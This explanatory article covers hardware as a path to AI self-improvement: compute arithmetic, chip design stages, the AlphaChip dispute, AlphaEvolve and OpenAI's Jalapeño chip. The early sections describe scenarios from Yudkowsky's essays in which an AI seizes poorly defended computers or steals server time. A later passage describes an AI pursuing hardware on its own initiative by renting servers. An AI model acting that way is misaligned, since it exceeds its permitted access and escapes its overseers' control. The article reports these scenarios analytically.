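# Custom chips and other hardware upgrades as a route to AI self-improvement

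## How chips are made and how they make AI more capable

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps produce a more capable version of itself, or a more capable successor, which then does the same. Most discussion of it concerns software. For example, Anthropic reported that its language model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that people's time for reviewing such code had become a new bottleneck. But AI also runs on chips, and a system with more computing power can usually do more. An AI could therefore in principle improve itself or its successors through hardware, by helping engineers design better chips, helping factories make more of them, or gaining access to chips already installed.

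*Compute* is the computing power available for training and running AI. Training produces a model by using large amounts of data to adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. Both happen mostly on accelerators, chips that speed up AI work. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a programmable chip that does many calculations in parallel. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is designed for only one kind of work, such as running language models.

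### Origins of the idea

The British statistician I. J. Good stated the idea in a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He wrote that once people had a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the argument its standard form. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

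Good did not separate hardware from software as later writers do. He expected an ultraintelligent machine to consist largely of artificial neural circuitry working in parallel on a huge scale, and he worried about the price. At ten dollars per artificial neuron, he thought simulating a whole brain might cost a hundred billion dollars. He also thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary human intellect could build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. That is a very strong claim about what extra hardware can do, and he gave no evidence for it. The science-fiction author Vernor Vinge later took up the argument in his essay *Technological Singularity* and quoted Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to appear in the twentieth century.

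Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shifted the emphasis to software. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008) he imagined an AI that rewrites its own thinking procedures, and called hardware improvement "in some ways the least interesting factor". But the essay also includes a hardware scenario, in which an AI running on a thousand processors would need fifty years to make its planned changes to itself. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents a larger cloud, which gives it several orders of magnitude more hardware to run the same methods on.

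Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, listed more computing power, faster computers, and better algorithms as three things an AI could invest in. In his fastest scenario, the AI buys or steals time on other people's servers, so it doesn't need to build chip factories first. Whether such reinvestment speeds up or dies away depends on the size of the returns, which he treated as an open problem.

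A sceptical post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy points out that computing power grew by about 60% a year for decades, roughly a ten-billion-fold rise, without changing the nature of human existence. The comparison is limited because people did nearly all the research in those decades and computers did calculations for them. Still, it shows that a vast increase in raw computing power is not by itself an intelligence explosion.

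### Compute as a product

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, give a simple formula for the compute that goes into a training run:

compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of that peak in use × time

Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. If a company runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, each at 40% of its peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the chips perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifteenth as much.

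Because the factors multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the total. The share of peak performance in use is below 100% in every large cluster, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, gives a typical range of 30–50% for large distributed training runs in its guide to *Estimation*. A team that moves from 30% to 50% gets two thirds more compute from the same chips, and can do so through software changes alone.

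Sevilla and colleagues also describe how to calculate the same total from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Running an example through a neural network takes about two operations per connection, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust each connection takes about four more, so training takes roughly six operations per connection for every example. For a language model, the examples are tokens, the word fragments in which it reads and writes text. A model with a trillion parameters (connections), all active on each of 50 trillion tokens, needs 6 × 10¹² × 5 × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is what the imaginary cluster supplies.

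### What extra compute buys

The most direct use of additional compute is to train a new model in a larger run, with more parameters, more data, or both. Researchers can also use compute for experiments, doing many small training runs to find out which methods are worth using in a large one.

The other uses of extra chips leave the model unchanged. A company with more chips can run more copies at once. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, so the imaginary cluster could at best generate about 20 million tokens per second from its trillion-parameter model, enough for 400,000 copies each writing 50 tokens per second. Real figures are lower because the arithmetic circuits often sit idle during inference while they wait for memory. People who worry about self-improvement still watch the size of clusters, because the machines that trained a model can later run it as a very large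 workforce.

Extra compute can also support longer reasoning. Current models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, or try a problem several times and keep the best attempt, and each extra step uses more compute. Making answers faster is harder, because the hardware must read the model's active parameters from memory to produce each token. Splitting the model across more chips lets them read in parallel, but eventually the delay in passing results between chips cancels the gain. After that, only better chips or better links between them help.

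### Why ability rises more slowly than compute

More compute generally gives better models, but doubling compute does not double ability in any ordinary sense. Games show this most clearly because players have numerical ratings. *The Curve of Capability*, a 2010 essay on the forum LessWrong, observed that each doubling of computing power raised the ratings of chess and Go programs by a roughly constant amount, so equal gains in rating require two, four, eight and then sixteen times the original power. The benefit of more compute also depends on the algorithm. For years, faster processors did not improve Go programs at all, until programmers adopted a new search method that could use the extra speed.

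Language models show a similar pattern during training. Each further cut of the same percentage in prediction error takes a multiple of the compute used for the last one, partly because larger runs also need more data, and useful data run short. Running more copies of a model also has limits, since some work has to happen in sequence. Yudkowsky remarked in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred could do in a hundred years.

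To illustrate diminishing returns, Yudkowsky guessed in *Hard Takeoff* that a 10,000-fold increase in computing power might make an AI only ten times faster at improving things. Read as a power law, this means that ability grows with the fourth root of compute, so one doubling adds about 19%. He thought biology gave grounds for more optimism, because humans have a brain about three times as large as that of a standard primate of our size, and evolution did not need exponentially more brain for each further gain in intelligence. But he warned that analogies with biology are shaky, and he added the condition that software must improve along with the hardware. His argument seems to me to depend mostly on that condition, and Go programs got stuck because they did not meet it.

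Researchers use the term *effective compute* for compute adjusted for software efficiency. An algorithm that reaches the same result with half the operations doubles effective compute.

### General and specialised chips

An AI company can get more from each chip by using chips designed for AI instead of general-purpose ones. Nearly all the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the results, so a chip designed for that work can be more efficient in several ways.

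The largest saving often comes from moving data less. Fetching a number from memory outside the chip can take a hundred or more times as much energy as multiplying it. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an AI chip introduced in 2016, arranges its multipliers in a grid. Each multiplier passes its numbers to its neighbour, so the chip loads a number once and uses it many times.

Chips for neural networks can also use lower-precision numbers, because the networks tolerate rounding. The area of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles, so an 8-bit multiplier takes up about a quarter of the space of a 16-bit one, and 8-bit numbers need half the memory traffic. Designers can also leave out circuitry the workload doesn't use, such as graphics functions, high-precision arithmetic for scientific simulation, and much of the machinery that fetches and decodes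 instructions in a programmable chip.

GPU makers have also specialised their chips for AI. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have dedicated circuits for multiplying grids of numbers, and in 2022 its H100 added 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. An ASIC's advantage over a modern GPU is therefore much smaller than its advantage over an ordinary processor, and it depends on the workload staying the same.

An ASIC's weak point is that, unlike software, it cannot be changed once it is made. If model designers switch to an operation that the chip handles badly, or need more memory than it has, the savings shrink or disappear. The company Taalas has taken specialization as far as anyone, building chips with one model etched into the circuits. These chips have reached up to 17,000 tokens per second, but they can never run any other model. An ASIC also has high fixed costs, because the design work costs the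 same whether the company makes a thousand chips or a million.

This trade-off matters for self-improvement because the chip that best suits an existing model may be the worst one for its successor, if the successor has a different structure. An AI company can reduce this risk somewhat by having its chip designers ask its model designers what they plan to build next.

### From specification to data centre

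A chip begins as a specification of which workloads it must run, how fast it must run them, how much power it can use and how much it can cost. Architects then decide how many arithmetic units the chip will have, how much memory will sit next to them, and how data will travel between them. They test this plan on simulated workloads, because a mistake at this stage would waste the work that follows.

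Engineers then write register-transfer level (RTL) code, which resembles a programming language and specifies what each part of the chip stores and computes at every tick of the clock. Meanwhile, they verify the design by simulating it on enormous numbers of inputs and proving some of its properties mathematically. They often also load it onto a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with reconfigurable circuits, to test it before manufacturing. Verification commonly takes more effort than writing the RTL code because engineers can't fix a faulty circuit once the chip is made and can, at best, work around the error in software.

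During layout, electronic design automation (EDA) software translates the RTL code into logic gates, positions every gate and memory block, and draws the wires between them. Engineers judge the result by power, performance and area (PPA). Improving one of these often worsens another. For example, a faster circuit tends to draw more power. Area matters because a larger circuit costs more to make. If signals arrive too late along some wire, the engineers change the layout, or even the RTL code. Once the design passes every check, they send it to be manufactured, a step called tape-out.

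Until tape-out, the chip exists only as files. This matters for AI because language models can read and write RTL code much as they do other code, and can run the software that checks it. After tape-out, the work is physical and is usually done by a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs in a factory called a fab. The foundry needs masks, which are stencils that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. Its machines use light to project each pattern onto a silicon wafer, then etch, coat and treat the surface. Repeating this for every layer takes months. Technicians then test the wafer, cut it into chips and discard the faulty ones.

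Next, a packaging plant mounts the chip together with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data, and connects both to the rest of the system. Epoch AI named packaging as one of the constraints on the supply of AI chips in its analysis of growth prospects to 2030, so a shortage of packaging capacity can delay a design that is otherwise ready.

The packaged chip needs software before it can do useful work. Programmers write compilers, which translate a model into the chip's instructions, and kernels, the short routines that carry out the model's most frequent calculations. With poor kernels, a fast chip uses only a small share of its peak capacity. Finally, technicians install the chips in servers, link them by a network, and connect them to power and cooling. The work done at the specification stage adds to the compute in the formula only after all these steps are finished. Even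 if an AI reduced design time to zero, the later stages would still have to be completed.

### Better chips, more chips, or somebody else's

Hardware can provide more compute in three ways, which act on different parts of the formula. Better chips perform more operations per second, and a chip suited to its workload also uses a larger share of its peak speed. Making more chips adds to the world's stock. Buying, renting or stealing existing chips moves part of that stock to a new user without enlarging it.

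Much of the past growth in training compute came from using more chips. Epoch AI attributed about 40% of this growth to hardware quantity among the ten largest models, and 48% among the five largest. Better chips clearly mattered too, but a company that had waited for them without buying more chips would have fallen far behind.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, projected that the leading AI company's compute would grow about 40-fold by December 2027. It attributed a factor of roughly ten to growth in the world's stock of AI compute, at 2.25 times a year, and a factor of four to the company's rising share of that stock, at 1.5 times a year. These projections may turn out wrong, but the split is useful because the two sources have different limits. The world's stock can keep growing for as long as people build fabs and power stations, but one company's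 share can't exceed 100%, and other owners will want to keep their chips long before it gets that high.

Gaining access to existing chips is much faster than making new ones. The chips are already designed, made and installed, so a new user can start as soon as the software runs. This is why Yudkowsky's fastest scenario begins with other people's servers.

### Assisting engineers and acting alone

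People have used computers to design computers for decades. Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* argues that this is different from having engineers who are themselves programs running on the chips they design. His test for self-improvement was to change the computers and see what happens to the rate of progress. If Intel's engineers in 2008 had had to work with machines from 1998, or had received sealed machines from 2018, he guessed that the time for chips to double in power, then about eighteen months, would have shifted by a month or so either way. If the engineers were programs running on the chips, giving them chips six doublings ahead would make them think and work 64 times as fast.

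Yudkowsky said he had no inside knowledge of Intel. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on hardware from 1998. Yudkowsky replied that the engineers would link many old machines together and spend somewhat more, though he conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a real obstacle. *The Curve of Capability* notes that each generation of computers takes about twice the computing power of the last to design in a given time. This partly reconciles the two positions, because it means that better computers were necessary for progress in chips but much of their extra power went into keeping up with harder design work.

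An AI that writes RTL code falls between Yudkowsky's two cases. It does part of the engineers' work, and faster chips speed up that part because the AI runs on chips. Whether it is assisting or acting autonomously depends on who makes the decisions. An AI assists when people set the goal, choose among its results, approve the tape-out and pay the foundry. It acts autonomously when it pursues more hardware on its own initiative and carries out the steps without anyone's approval. A system could therefore do almost all the engineering on a chip and still be an assistant, while a system with no skill at chip design could act autonomously by renting servers with money it controls.

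New hardware also helps a model's successor more than it helps the model itself. Good mentioned a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He saw no great difficulty in this, since the machine could improve itself "by acquiring new equipment". For a present-day model, new equipment means more copies, faster answers and longer reasoning, but its parameters stay the same. Developers can use the extra compute to train a successor, though the training run may last months. A newly designed chip takes even longer to arrive, and by then developers will probably have replaced the model that helped design it. Any hardware gains for a running model will therefore most likely come from chips that already exist.

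## AlphaChip: machine learning in the layout of Google's AI chips

AlphaChip is a machine-learning method that Google has used since 2020 to lay out parts of its TPUs. It is the first well-known case of AI helping to design the chips that run AI. Its inventors, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, complained in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that chip designers have to guess what models will look like two to five years ahead. They already hoped for a "symbiotic relationship" in which AI shortens chip design and better chips speed up AI. However, AlphaChip handles only one stage of layout, and researchers still disagree about whether it does this better than older software.

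### What floorplanning decides

A modern chip contains dozens of blocks, which engineers lay out separately. Each block has two kinds of component. Macros are large ready-made rectangles, many of them memory arrays. Standard cells are tiny logic gates, often millions of them. A netlist lists the connections between all these components. AlphaChip chooses positions for the macros, and other software then fits the standard cells into the remaining space.

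The positions matter because they largely determine the wiring. Long wires use more power and delay signals. Each region of the chip also has limited room for wires, so if too many need to cross it (congestion), some must take a detour or the layout fails. Signals also have to arrive before the next clock tick. If the clock ticks every 1.3 nanoseconds and a signal needs 1.4, its slack is −0.1 nanoseconds. Engineers track the worst slack on the chip and the total of all negative slacks, and they want both as close to zero as possible.

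Nobody knows the exact wire length until the wires are in place, so designers estimate it. Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, explains the usual estimate, which takes the smallest rectangle around all the points that a connection must join and adds its width to its height:

estimated length = (max x − min x) + (max y − min y)

For points at (1, 2), (4, 6) and (3, 3), that gives 3 + 4 = 7. A computer can add up these values for a whole block very quickly, while a full evaluation with commercial design software takes hours and sometimes more than a day.

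That delay is a large part of why floorplanning is hard. *Towards Machine Learning for Placement and Routing in Chip Design* (2022) puts the usual number of macros below 1,000. Even 100 macros on a 30-by-30 grid could be arranged in about 10²⁹⁵ ways if overlaps are allowed. According to Mirhoseini and colleagues, human experts spent weeks iterating with the existing tools to find a good arrangement.

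### How AlphaChip places the macros

AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Before it starts, other software groups the millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters and divides the block into a grid. AlphaChip then places the macros one at a time, starting with the largest while there is still room for them.

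At each step a neural network takes in the netlist, the layout so far, the next macro, and a map of the grid squares where that macro is allowed to go. It gives each allowed square a probability, and the macro goes into one of them. Once all the macros are down, a simple physical simulation positions the clusters of standard cells. Connected clusters pull on each other like springs, and overlapping ones push apart. The program then scores the whole layout. In the version that outside researchers later tested, the score was

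cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

with each term scaled to a comparable size. Density measures how tightly components crowd together. In the 2020 version it was a fixed limit, and only wire length and congestion counted towards the reward.

The reward is the negative of the cost, and the network receives it only after placing the last macro. It therefore has to learn over many attempts which of its hundred or so moves helped. Mirhoseini and colleagues say this takes hundreds of thousands of examples, so each score has to be ready within milliseconds. Commercial design software is too slow to provide the scores during training, so AlphaChip never optimises timing or power directly and relies on shorter wires and less congestion to improve them.

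AlphaChip's developers first train it on a set of practice blocks, so it can apply what it has learned to new blocks, whereas older placement programs start afresh on each one. According to Google Research's *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, it can then place a new block in under a second, or train further on that block for a better result. Twelve hours of this extra training gave better results than 24 hours of training from scratch.

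### The claims in *Nature*

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues published the method in *Nature* as *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021). They wrote that five decades of attempts to automate floorplanning had failed, and that engineers took months to do it while their method took less than six hours. They claimed its layouts matched or beat human ones on power, performance and area, and also beat those of two older programs.

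One of those programs used simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s. It starts with a complete layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps changes that improve the layout's score and, to avoid getting stuck too early, some that worsen it, but it accepts fewer of the latter as the run goes on. The other program, RePlAce, treats components as electric charges that repel one another until they spread out.

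The six-hour figure does not include the 48 hours of training on 20 practice blocks. Markov considers the omission misleading. It matters less if a company reuses the trained network on many blocks, as Google intended, but someone laying out a single block would have to count the training time.

### The dispute

The first challenge came from a second team at Google, which reported that simulated annealing beat AlphaChip when given more kinds of moves and a better starting layout. In 2022 a Google committee declined to let the team publish, saying the experiments did not support the conclusions. Google also fired a researcher who had disputed the AlphaChip work. He sued for wrongful dismissal and alleged fraud. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) deny the allegation and cite a court declaration that he had told a Google investigator he had no evidence for his suspicion.

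Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), at the University of California, San Diego, tried to replicate the method in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They reconstructed key parts of the program for which Google had not released source code and ran it on public chip designs. Simulated annealing and a commercial tool from Cadence both did better. In September 2023 *Nature* attached a note to the 2021 paper warning readers that its performance claims were in question (quoted in AIwire, 2023). A commentary that had introduced the paper in *Nature* was retracted by its author.

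*Nature* finished its investigation in April 2024. Goldie and colleagues quote the journal's physical sciences editor as writing that "there is little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024 the journal removed the note and published an addendum by the authors. The same month, Google released a version of AlphaChip already trained on TPU blocks.

Markov was not satisfied. He argued that the paper gave too little detail about its human competitors, that the formula it used to score layouts ignored timing, and that the coarse grid kept macros out of better positions. He also objected that the paper didn't disclose its use of starting positions from commercial software. He suggested that Google might be using AlphaChip on blocks that don't limit a chip's speed, simply because it was an in-house tool.

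Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego group had tested a crippled version of AlphaChip. It had not been trained on practice blocks, which they compared to testing a Go program that had never seen a game of Go. It also used half as many GPUs as the original, and 26 processes to gather experience instead of 512. The group had stopped training too early, they said, and had used 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing processes, while Google's blocks were below 7 nanometres. They also pointed out that Markov had not disclosed that he co-wrote the unpublished Google paper, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Goldie and Mirhoseini were defending their best-known work, and Kahng had helped write RePlAce.

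### What the later tests measured

The San Diego group answered most of these objections with new experiments. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025, tests Google's own pre-trained version and trains it further on each chip. The group used 256 processes to gather experience, doubled the suggested length of training, and added 7-nanometre designs. It then ran every layout through Cadence's software to measure the finished circuit. These are the results for BlackParrot, an open-source processor with four cores, in a 45-nanometre process:

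| Method | Cost score | Wire (metres) | Power (watts) | Total negative slack (ns) | Computing (CPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4.57 | −1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4.51 | −3,013 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4.49 | −868 | 0.3 |
| Cadence's placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4.43 | −356 | 2.6 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4.47 | −322 | under 12 hours' work |

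The human expert has the worst cost score in the table and the best timing, which suggests that AlphaChip's problem lies partly in what it optimises. Cheng and colleagues checked this by ranking 30 AlphaChip layouts of another processor, Ariane, first by cost score and then by their results on the finished circuit. The correlation between the rankings, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relation, was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power, and below 0.1 for both measures of timing. Goldie and colleagues had dismissed a similar finding in the 2023 study, saying that machine learning often works with noisy targets. That's true in general, but timing correlations this close to zero give little reason to expect better timing from a better score.

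BlackParrot is one of the harder cases for AlphaChip. Across nine combinations of chip and manufacturing process, simulated annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven, while AlphaChip had better total timing in most. But timing results are erratic. When the group trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the same design, the total negative slack ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. Human experts beat pre-trained AlphaChip in five of the six cases with larger chips, and Cadence's placer had the shortest wires in eight of the nine combinations.

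The tests supported Google on some points. Removing the starting positions generated by commercial software made no clear difference, so Markov's objection about them seems to concern disclosure more than performance. Pre-training on other blocks also helped with an enlarged design of 532 macros, where training from scratch failed. But it saved little time on the ordinary Ariane design, whereas Goldie and colleagues had reported that pre-trained AlphaChip produced in six hours what otherwise took 48.

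The main evidence still missing is an independent test on Google's own AI chips. In May 2020 Google ran a blind comparison on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts without knowing where they came from, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer 13 to 4, with three ties, and another 15 to 1, with four ties. Human designers came second overall. This is the best evidence in AlphaChip's favour, but the blocks are secret and the software licences don't allow Google to publish a full comparison. Google's second team also had access to TPU blocks and reached the opposite conclusion about simulated annealing. Google did not supply benchmark results when Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked for them.

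Both sides may have measured correctly. AlphaChip may suit TPU blocks, particularly when it has been trained on earlier versions of the same block, and do poorly on other designs. On the public evidence, it is a working placement method, but nobody outside Google has confirmed that it is better than other methods. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful published reproduction by others.

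### How much of Google's chips it laid out

In 2024 Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* stated that the company had used the method in its last three TPU generations. According to Goldie and colleagues, Google taped out 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e in August 2020, 15 in the v5p in September 2021, and 25 in Trillium in October 2022. It also adopted seven in Axion, a general-purpose processor. They report that the proportion of blocks laid out by AlphaChip rose with each TPU generation, as did its lead over human experts. These counts don't measure the share of each chip's area, since blocks vary in size. Google's *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* reports that AlphaChip was also used in Ironwood, a later generation.

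This use is some evidence that AlphaChip is useful, because a TPU is an expensive product and its engineers have good reason to reject bad layouts. Goldie and colleagues say it took them a long time to win the TPU team's trust, even after AlphaChip was ahead on the metrics. But a useful layout tool can have a small effect on a chip's computing power. In the BlackParrot example, the best layout had 30% less wire than AlphaChip's and used only 3% less power.

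AlphaChip also starts late in the design process, receiving a netlist only after people have settled the chip's specification and architecture. Those decisions produce most of the savings that specialised chips offer, and AlphaChip can't change them. Google told AIwire that it wanted to show how AI could help human designers work faster, and that it did not intend to replace them.

### AlphaEvolve's change to a circuit

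Google next let AI alter the circuit description itself. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) introduced in May 2025, uses language models to write many variants of a program. It tests them automatically and bases further variants on the best ones. Google applied it to the Verilog code for a circuit that TPUs use to multiply grids of numbers. Verilog is a common language for RTL code.

AlphaEvolve removed bits that the circuit didn't need. If a sum can never exceed 1,000, for example, ten binary digits are enough to hold it, and a circuit with twelve wastes wires and logic on two digits that are always zero. After checks confirmed that the rewritten circuit still did the same job, Google included it in a forthcoming TPU. Engineers can prove mathematically that the old and new versions of a circuit like this give the same output for every possible input. The task therefore suits AI well,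 because a wrong suggestion wastes little more than the time needed to reject it.

The gain was small. According to the AlphaEvolve white paper, software at a later stage of the design process independently found the same redundancy, so it would probably have removed those bits from the TPU anyway. AlphaEvolve did more for Google's supply of compute by finding a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in the company's data centres. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources without any new chip.

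Google DeepMind (2026) reported in May that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool in the design of the next TPUs. In two days it also found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next-generation TPUs, but he didn't quantify the saving. AlphaEvolve became generally available to Google Cloud customers in July 2026, according to the updated version of *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025).

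### Commercial tools and Ricursive Intelligence

Most chip companies buy their design software, so AI also reaches chip design through the companies that sell it. Synopsys's DSO.ai and Cadence's Cerebrus run the layout software many times with different settings, learn which combinations give good power, performance and area, and concentrate on those. Much like AlphaChip, they save engineers manual work at a stage where the circuit's function is already fixed. Newer products work on earlier stages of design. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) lists two from February 2026: Cadence's ChipStack AI Super Agent, for design and verification, and a set of AI agents from Siemens for its verification software.

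Goldie and Mirhoseini now want to automate the whole design. In 2025 they founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to build self-improving systems, "starting with chip design", according to the *Ricursive Intelligence* page of its investor Lightspeed. Peddie, in *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*, reports that by January 2026 the company had raised $335 million at a $4 billion valuation, with fewer than ten employees. It proposes to cut chip design from years to weeks. Its founders talk of a "designless" industry, in which a company could order a custom chip without a design team, as many already order chips without owning a factory.

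*Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*, by Sequoia Capital, another investor, says that a leading-edge chip takes 18 to 36 months to design and that designing a 3-nanometre chip costs $600–650 million, with human labour making up half or more of such costs. An investor has an interest in making the problem look large, but the figures help show how much more Ricursive is attempting than AlphaChip did. If floorplanning took three months of a 24-month project and nothing else could proceed in the meantime, doing it instantly would shorten the project by an eighth. To get from years to weeks, Ricursive would also have to automate the architecture, the RTL code and the verification, where an AI has to work out what the circuit should do as well as where to put it.

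## OpenAI's Jalapeño chip and its work on AMD's circuits

Jalapeño is an AI chip that OpenAI designed with help from its own language models. It is the strongest case so far of AI improving a chip that has been manufactured. OpenAI's models rewrote some of the circuits, and the rewritten circuits work in the finished chip, whereas AlphaChip arranges components whose function people have already decided. OpenAI's models have since done similar work for AMD, which makes GPUs and general-purpose processors. Most of the figures for both projects come from OpenAI, and outsiders have checked only a few of them.

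### Who designed and made the chip

OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño in June with Broadcom, a company that helps other firms turn chip designs into products. OpenAI's engineers did the core design, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Broadcom contributed expertise in physical implementation and in the networking that links the chips, and the manufacturer Celestica worked on the boards and racks. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, makes the chip in a 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*.

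In the June announcement, OpenAI claimed only that its models had sped up parts of the chip's design and optimisation. Richard Ho, who leads the company's hardware work, gave more detail at an industry event covered in Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*. He said his engineers launch hundreds of AI agents (models that use software tools to work through a task on their own) to run verification, reduce circuit area, and adjust the design until every signal arrives on time.

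People still directed the work. In Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, Ho said the models made engineers more productive and did not replace any. The team used standard EDA software for the final checks before tape-out, to which he saw "no real alternative today". OpenAI's models therefore assisted the engineers, though with a much wider range of jobs than AlphaChip does.

### How long the design took

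OpenAI gives nine months as the time from initial design to tape-out. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, give about 16 months, and Tom's Hardware gives less than two years. These figures fit together because they cover different stretches of the same project:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team |
| Late 2024 | First concept of the architecture |
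| February 2025 | Engineers begin writing RTL code |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| May 2026 | First chips arrive from the factory |
| June 2026 | OpenAI presents the chip to the public |
| End of 2026 | First limited use in data centres (planned) |
| 2027 | Larger production, mostly late in the year (planned) |

The nine months run from the first RTL code to tape-out, the 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out, and the two years from the concept to the public presentation. A highlight in the June announcement described nine months "from design to production", which is misleading because the first samples took another six months to arrive, and large-scale production won't come until about three years after the first hiring.

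Ho said a chip usually takes 18 months to two years, often with older circuits to build on, but he didn't specify whether he was counting from the start of planning or from the first RTL code. OpenAI halved the usual time if he meant the first RTL code, but Jalapeño's 16 months are only slightly below the low end of his range if he meant the start of planning.

Factors other than AI could also explain the speed. In June Tom's Hardware pointed out that Broadcom reuses much of its circuitry from one customer's chip to the next, which shortens projects with or without AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Ho later said that the main die (the piece of silicon that does the computing) reused some interface circuits but that most of its RTL code was new, which makes reuse a weaker explanation. But the team also avoided risky technologies, such as stacking chips. Shan and colleagues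 accept the timeline as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but also credit a large budget, pragmatic decisions and an unusually good team.

OpenAI has since sent a revised version of the chip, B0, to the factory, and it delivers about 25% more performance per watt than the first version, A0. Tom's Hardware suggested that such a large gain may point to oversights in the first design, although it couldn't say whether people or AI had made them. If there were oversights, the time saved was somewhat less than the nine months imply, because part of the design work moved into the revision.

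Ho doubts that OpenAI will repeat such fast projects back to back. He said the underlying technologies would not be ready, and that a chip only 2% better than the last would not justify replacing a fleet. So even if design were instant, a company might wait for a new manufacturing process or type of memory before making its next chip. Still, OpenAI's second generation was approaching tape-out within a year of the first.

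### What the models changed in the circuits

In November 2026 OpenAI described the changes in more detail. Its engineers had started using o3-mini, a small reasoning model, in early 2025. The models worked on the matrix unit, which multiplies grids of numbers, and the vector unit, which applies one operation to many numbers at once. Together these units do most of the chip's arithmetic.

One method was to find a different arrangement of logic gates that gives the same answers. Another was to change how a calculation is divided into stages. A circuit that needs more than one clock tick has to store its partial results between ticks. If a stage ends just after four partial sums are added together instead of just before, the circuit has to store only one number instead of four. The models also found places where two calculations could share the same hardware.

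In the matrix unit, one redesigned multiplier used about 15% less area and took one clock cycle instead of two. A redesigned adder also used about 15% less area but still took two cycles. OpenAI's team estimates that the models' changes together reduced the area of standard cells, the small logic gates, by about 13% in the vector unit and 10% in the matrix unit. The company says tests of the manufactured chip confirmed that the optimised circuits work.

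OpenAI had given somewhat different figures in August at Hot Chips, a yearly conference for chip designers, where it reported a 10% smaller matrix unit and an 8% smaller vector unit. It also claimed improvements over human designs of 56% for a 16-bit multiplier, 21% for a circuit that multiplies and adds 4-bit numbers, and 10% for one that accumulates sums in 32 bits. Shan and colleagues noted that OpenAI didn't specify the voltage, temperature and manufacturing conditions behind its area figures.

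OpenAI has not explained why the vector unit's saving went from 8% to 13%. The August figure may have covered the whole unit, including memory, and the November figure only its standard cells. If standard cells made up about 60% of the unit, cutting their area by 13% would shrink the unit by about 8%. The matrix unit's figure would hardly change if that unit consisted almost entirely of arithmetic circuits. This is a guess, and a later recount or a different baseline could also explain the gap.

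In the Hot Chips figures, the gains are smaller for larger parts of the chip. The best multiplier improved by 56%, but the matrix unit that contains such circuits shrank by 10%. The effect on the whole chip must be smaller still, because much of a chip consists of memory, wiring and connections to other chips. OpenAI has not published how much of the main die each type of unit covers, but if the matrix units covered 30% and the vector units 10%, savings of 10% and 13% would free 3% and 1.3% of the die, or 4.3% in total.

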